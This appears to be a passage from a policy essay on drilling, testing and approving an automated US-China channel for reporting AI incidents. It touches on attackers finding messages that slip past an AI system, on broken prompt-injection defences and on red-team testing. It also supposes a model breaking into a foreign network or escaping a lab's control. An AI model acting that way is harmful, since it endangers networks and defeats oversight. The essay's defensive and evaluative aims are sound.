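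The last stage is an unannounced fallback drill. A few officials on each side agree on a month, a program picks the hour, and the test signals stop at that time. The duty officers know only that the channel has failed. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a drill during office hours at one end tests the night shift at the other. Some drills should fall on Thanksgiving and the Lunar New Year.

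A channel should pass each stage before starting the next. If a system can't read its own forms, a joint drill would mostly expose its weaknesses to the rival. After any change to the software or the AI models, both sides should repeat at least the solo tests and the shared set.

### What 300 clean drills can show

Suppose the two sides hold 300 independent drills and nothing fails. If each drill had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. When no drill fails, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

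| Highest failure rate still plausible | Clean drills needed | Time at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | 7 months |
| 1% | about 300 | almost 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 58 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 577 years |

A single failure in 300 drills raises the bound to about 1.6%. Changes to the system weaken the evidence more. If one side retrains its model every three months, weekly drills test each version only 13 times, and even if all 13 succeed, a failure rate of 21% remains plausible. Earlier drills still provide evidence about the parts that haven't changed, such as the cables and the officers, but an evaluator can't simply add all the drills together.

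A computer could run 30,000 invented events overnight, which would help test the software, but the drills in this calculation have to be independent. If engineers make 100 variations of each of 300 events, they have something closer to 300 trials than 30,000, because a system that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand the rest. These runs also don't test whether anyone would answer the phone.

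The calculation also holds only if real failures resemble those in the drills. If a system mishandles one message in 10,000 and an attacker discovers which one, the attacker will send that message, and the failure rate under attack will be 100%. Most of the prompt-injection defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had passed their developers' own tests. Each government should therefore also pay a skilled team to try to break its own system, with full knowledge of how it works and time to learn from failed attempts. The results won't give a failure rate, but an evaluator can learn how long the system held out and what broke it.

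### Tests and routine traffic between rivals

Rivals have tested their links together for decades, even when they agreed on little else. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the first American test message on the hotline, sent in August 1963, was "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", which used every letter and number key. The Soviet reply was "completely unintelligible", according to a newspaper report quoted in Space War's *Moscow calling Red phone line remains crucial in US Russia standoff*, and engineers had to make changes. Testing allowed them to find the problem before the link was needed in a crisis.

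After that, each side tested the line every hour. According to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*, the Americans often sent trivia such as baseball scores, and the Soviets preferred passages from the Russian classics. Changing the text was probably useful, because an operator can't confuse today's baseball score with yesterday's, and the translators got some practice. The two sides also tested the backup radio link through Tangier every day, according to Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines. That precaution was worthwhile because people accidentally cut the main cable several times.

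Hourly tests add up to 8,760 a year, so a link could be tested 30,000 times in under three and a half years. That makes a bound of 1 in 10,000 achievable for whether text gets through, but the tests are much weaker evidence of whether officials will talk. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Pentagon set up a line to the Russian military, and its spokesman said that the Russians "did pick up the other end" when American officers in Stuttgart made a test call (The Independent's *Hello?*). Answering a test has no political consequences for a government, whereas answering a call about a real incident does.

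Routine notifications are a better test because the messages have consequences. The United States and Russia exchanged 19,852 of them under New START between February 2011 and 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. That is about six a day, enough to keep officers in practice and expose confusing entries. The two countries' risk reduction centres also consulted regularly to resolve problems. Even at six a day, exchanging 30,000 messages would take almost 14 years.

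That traffic depended on New START. TIME reported that the American centre received more than 1,000 messages a year from Russia until Moscow suspended the treaty. The treaty has now expired, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that American budget cuts have reduced the capacity to carry out a successor. An evaluator should check that there will still be funding for night staff in five years.

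Governments know about their own missile launches, but they may not know about an AI incident until a company reports it. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the most advanced AI is in private companies, and that some recent security breaches became known only because the companies reported them. Drills for an AI incident channel should therefore measure the time from when a company's engineer notices that a model has broken into a foreign network to when a competent official in the other capital replies. A drill that starts with the message already written would miss what may be the longest delay.

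### The maritime talks between Washington and Beijing

The closest China and the United States come to a regular joint review is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which their militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The most recent session took place in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026. The two sides reviewed how they had applied their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft over the past year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They also agreed on the agenda for the 2027 working group meetings (Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026)).

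Godek and Elmgren cite this record to argue that the two countries can sustain talks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. The argument is reasonable, but the record is mixed. China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The Shanghai session also overlapped with a friendly meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, so it is weak evidence of how the talks would fare when relations are poor. The public statements don't include the review's findings.

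The agreement is still a useful model for reviewing the channel each year. Officers from both sides could hold a regularly scheduled meeting, which is harder to skip than one they have only promised to hold. They could go through the year's drills and real incidents together, case by case, and set the next year's programme before they leave.

### A simulated AI crisis

Governments may not be ready to exercise a joint channel if their own agencies don't know what to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation the institute ran in Washington in April 2025. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. They started with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They then faced signs of foreign interference, weaknesses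 in infrastructure, and a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

The teams struggled to decide how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and that a plan covering all of them seemed impossible. IST concluded that current ways of responding to crises may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats.

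The exercise was a single workshop, IST published no scores, and the players had no automated channel to test, so it can't be used to estimate how often a government would fail. It does identify something worth testing. Huang is probably right that nobody can write a plan for every AI crisis, but a fallback doesn't need one, because officers can stop the automated exchange and reach their counterparts before anyone knows what caused the trouble.

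They would still need to know when to call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article in which Christopher LaRoche argues that China and the United States have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Both governments could run an exercise like IST's at home, record when they would have contacted the other side, and compare the answers.

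### Secrecy, suspended talks and false alarms

Militaries will object that drills reveal secrets, because a rival that watches enough of them learns which forgeries get through and how slowly officers respond on a holiday. The two sides can reduce this risk by using invented events and a copy of the system that isn't connected to real sensors, and by reporting only whether a reply met the time limit, not the exact time. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who similarly suggests that cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. Each side still has to trust that the other's results came from the system actually in use.

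Governments also suspend talks to punish each other. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, notes that China halted talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Technical staff could run the drills under a separate agreement, without ministers or press releases, so that cancelling them would be a weaker political signal. This might help, but a government that is angry enough will cancel the drills anyway.

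The approval should therefore expire automatically. For example, if the two sides go three months without a joint drill, automated manoeuvres and offers would switch off, while people could still send notices. This would remove the automation just as relations get worse, but that is also when an untested system is most likely to face a new situation, and a government that has stopped answering drills may not answer the fallback either.

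Subjects on which both governments will cooperate may also be hard to find. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people involved in unofficial AI talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Both groups are tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap between them is a reason to begin with a few routine drills on lost contact and leave bargaining for later.

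The most serious objection to drills is that someone may mistake one for the real thing, a danger shown by NORAD's 1979 false alarm. Test messages should have their own signing key, and the programs that can move ships should reject anything signed with it. An attacker might then try to pass off a real warning as a test, so officers need a fixed phrase, sent over a second link, that ends any drill at once.

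Surprise drills can't carry a label that the duty officers would see, so they have to be harmless even if everyone believes they are real. A drill that only stops the test signals meets this condition, provided both sides keep to the rule that silence leads only to a handover. If either government's forces would raise their alert level when the channel went quiet, both the drill and the channel would be unsafe. The officials who know about the drill should be able to call it off, and both sides should postpone drills during a real crisis.

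### When to refuse approval

Refusing approval needn't cut off communication, because people can keep using the hotline and sending notices while engineers fix the automated part. An evaluator should refuse if any of the following is true:

- A message from the rival, or a sudden silence, can fire a weapon or raise an alert without an officer's decision.
- The two sides haven't run the shared test set on the versions they will use, or still disagree about a serious event in it.
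- Either side reports how many false messages it accepts without reporting how many true ones it rejects.
- In surprise drills, including those at night and on holidays, a competent person doesn't answer within the agreed time.
- One fault or attack can disable both the main link and the backup.
- The claimed failure rate is lower than the number of independent trials can support.
- Nobody with full knowledge of the system has tried hard to break it.
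- The approval has no expiry date, or stays valid after a model changes or the joint drills stop.
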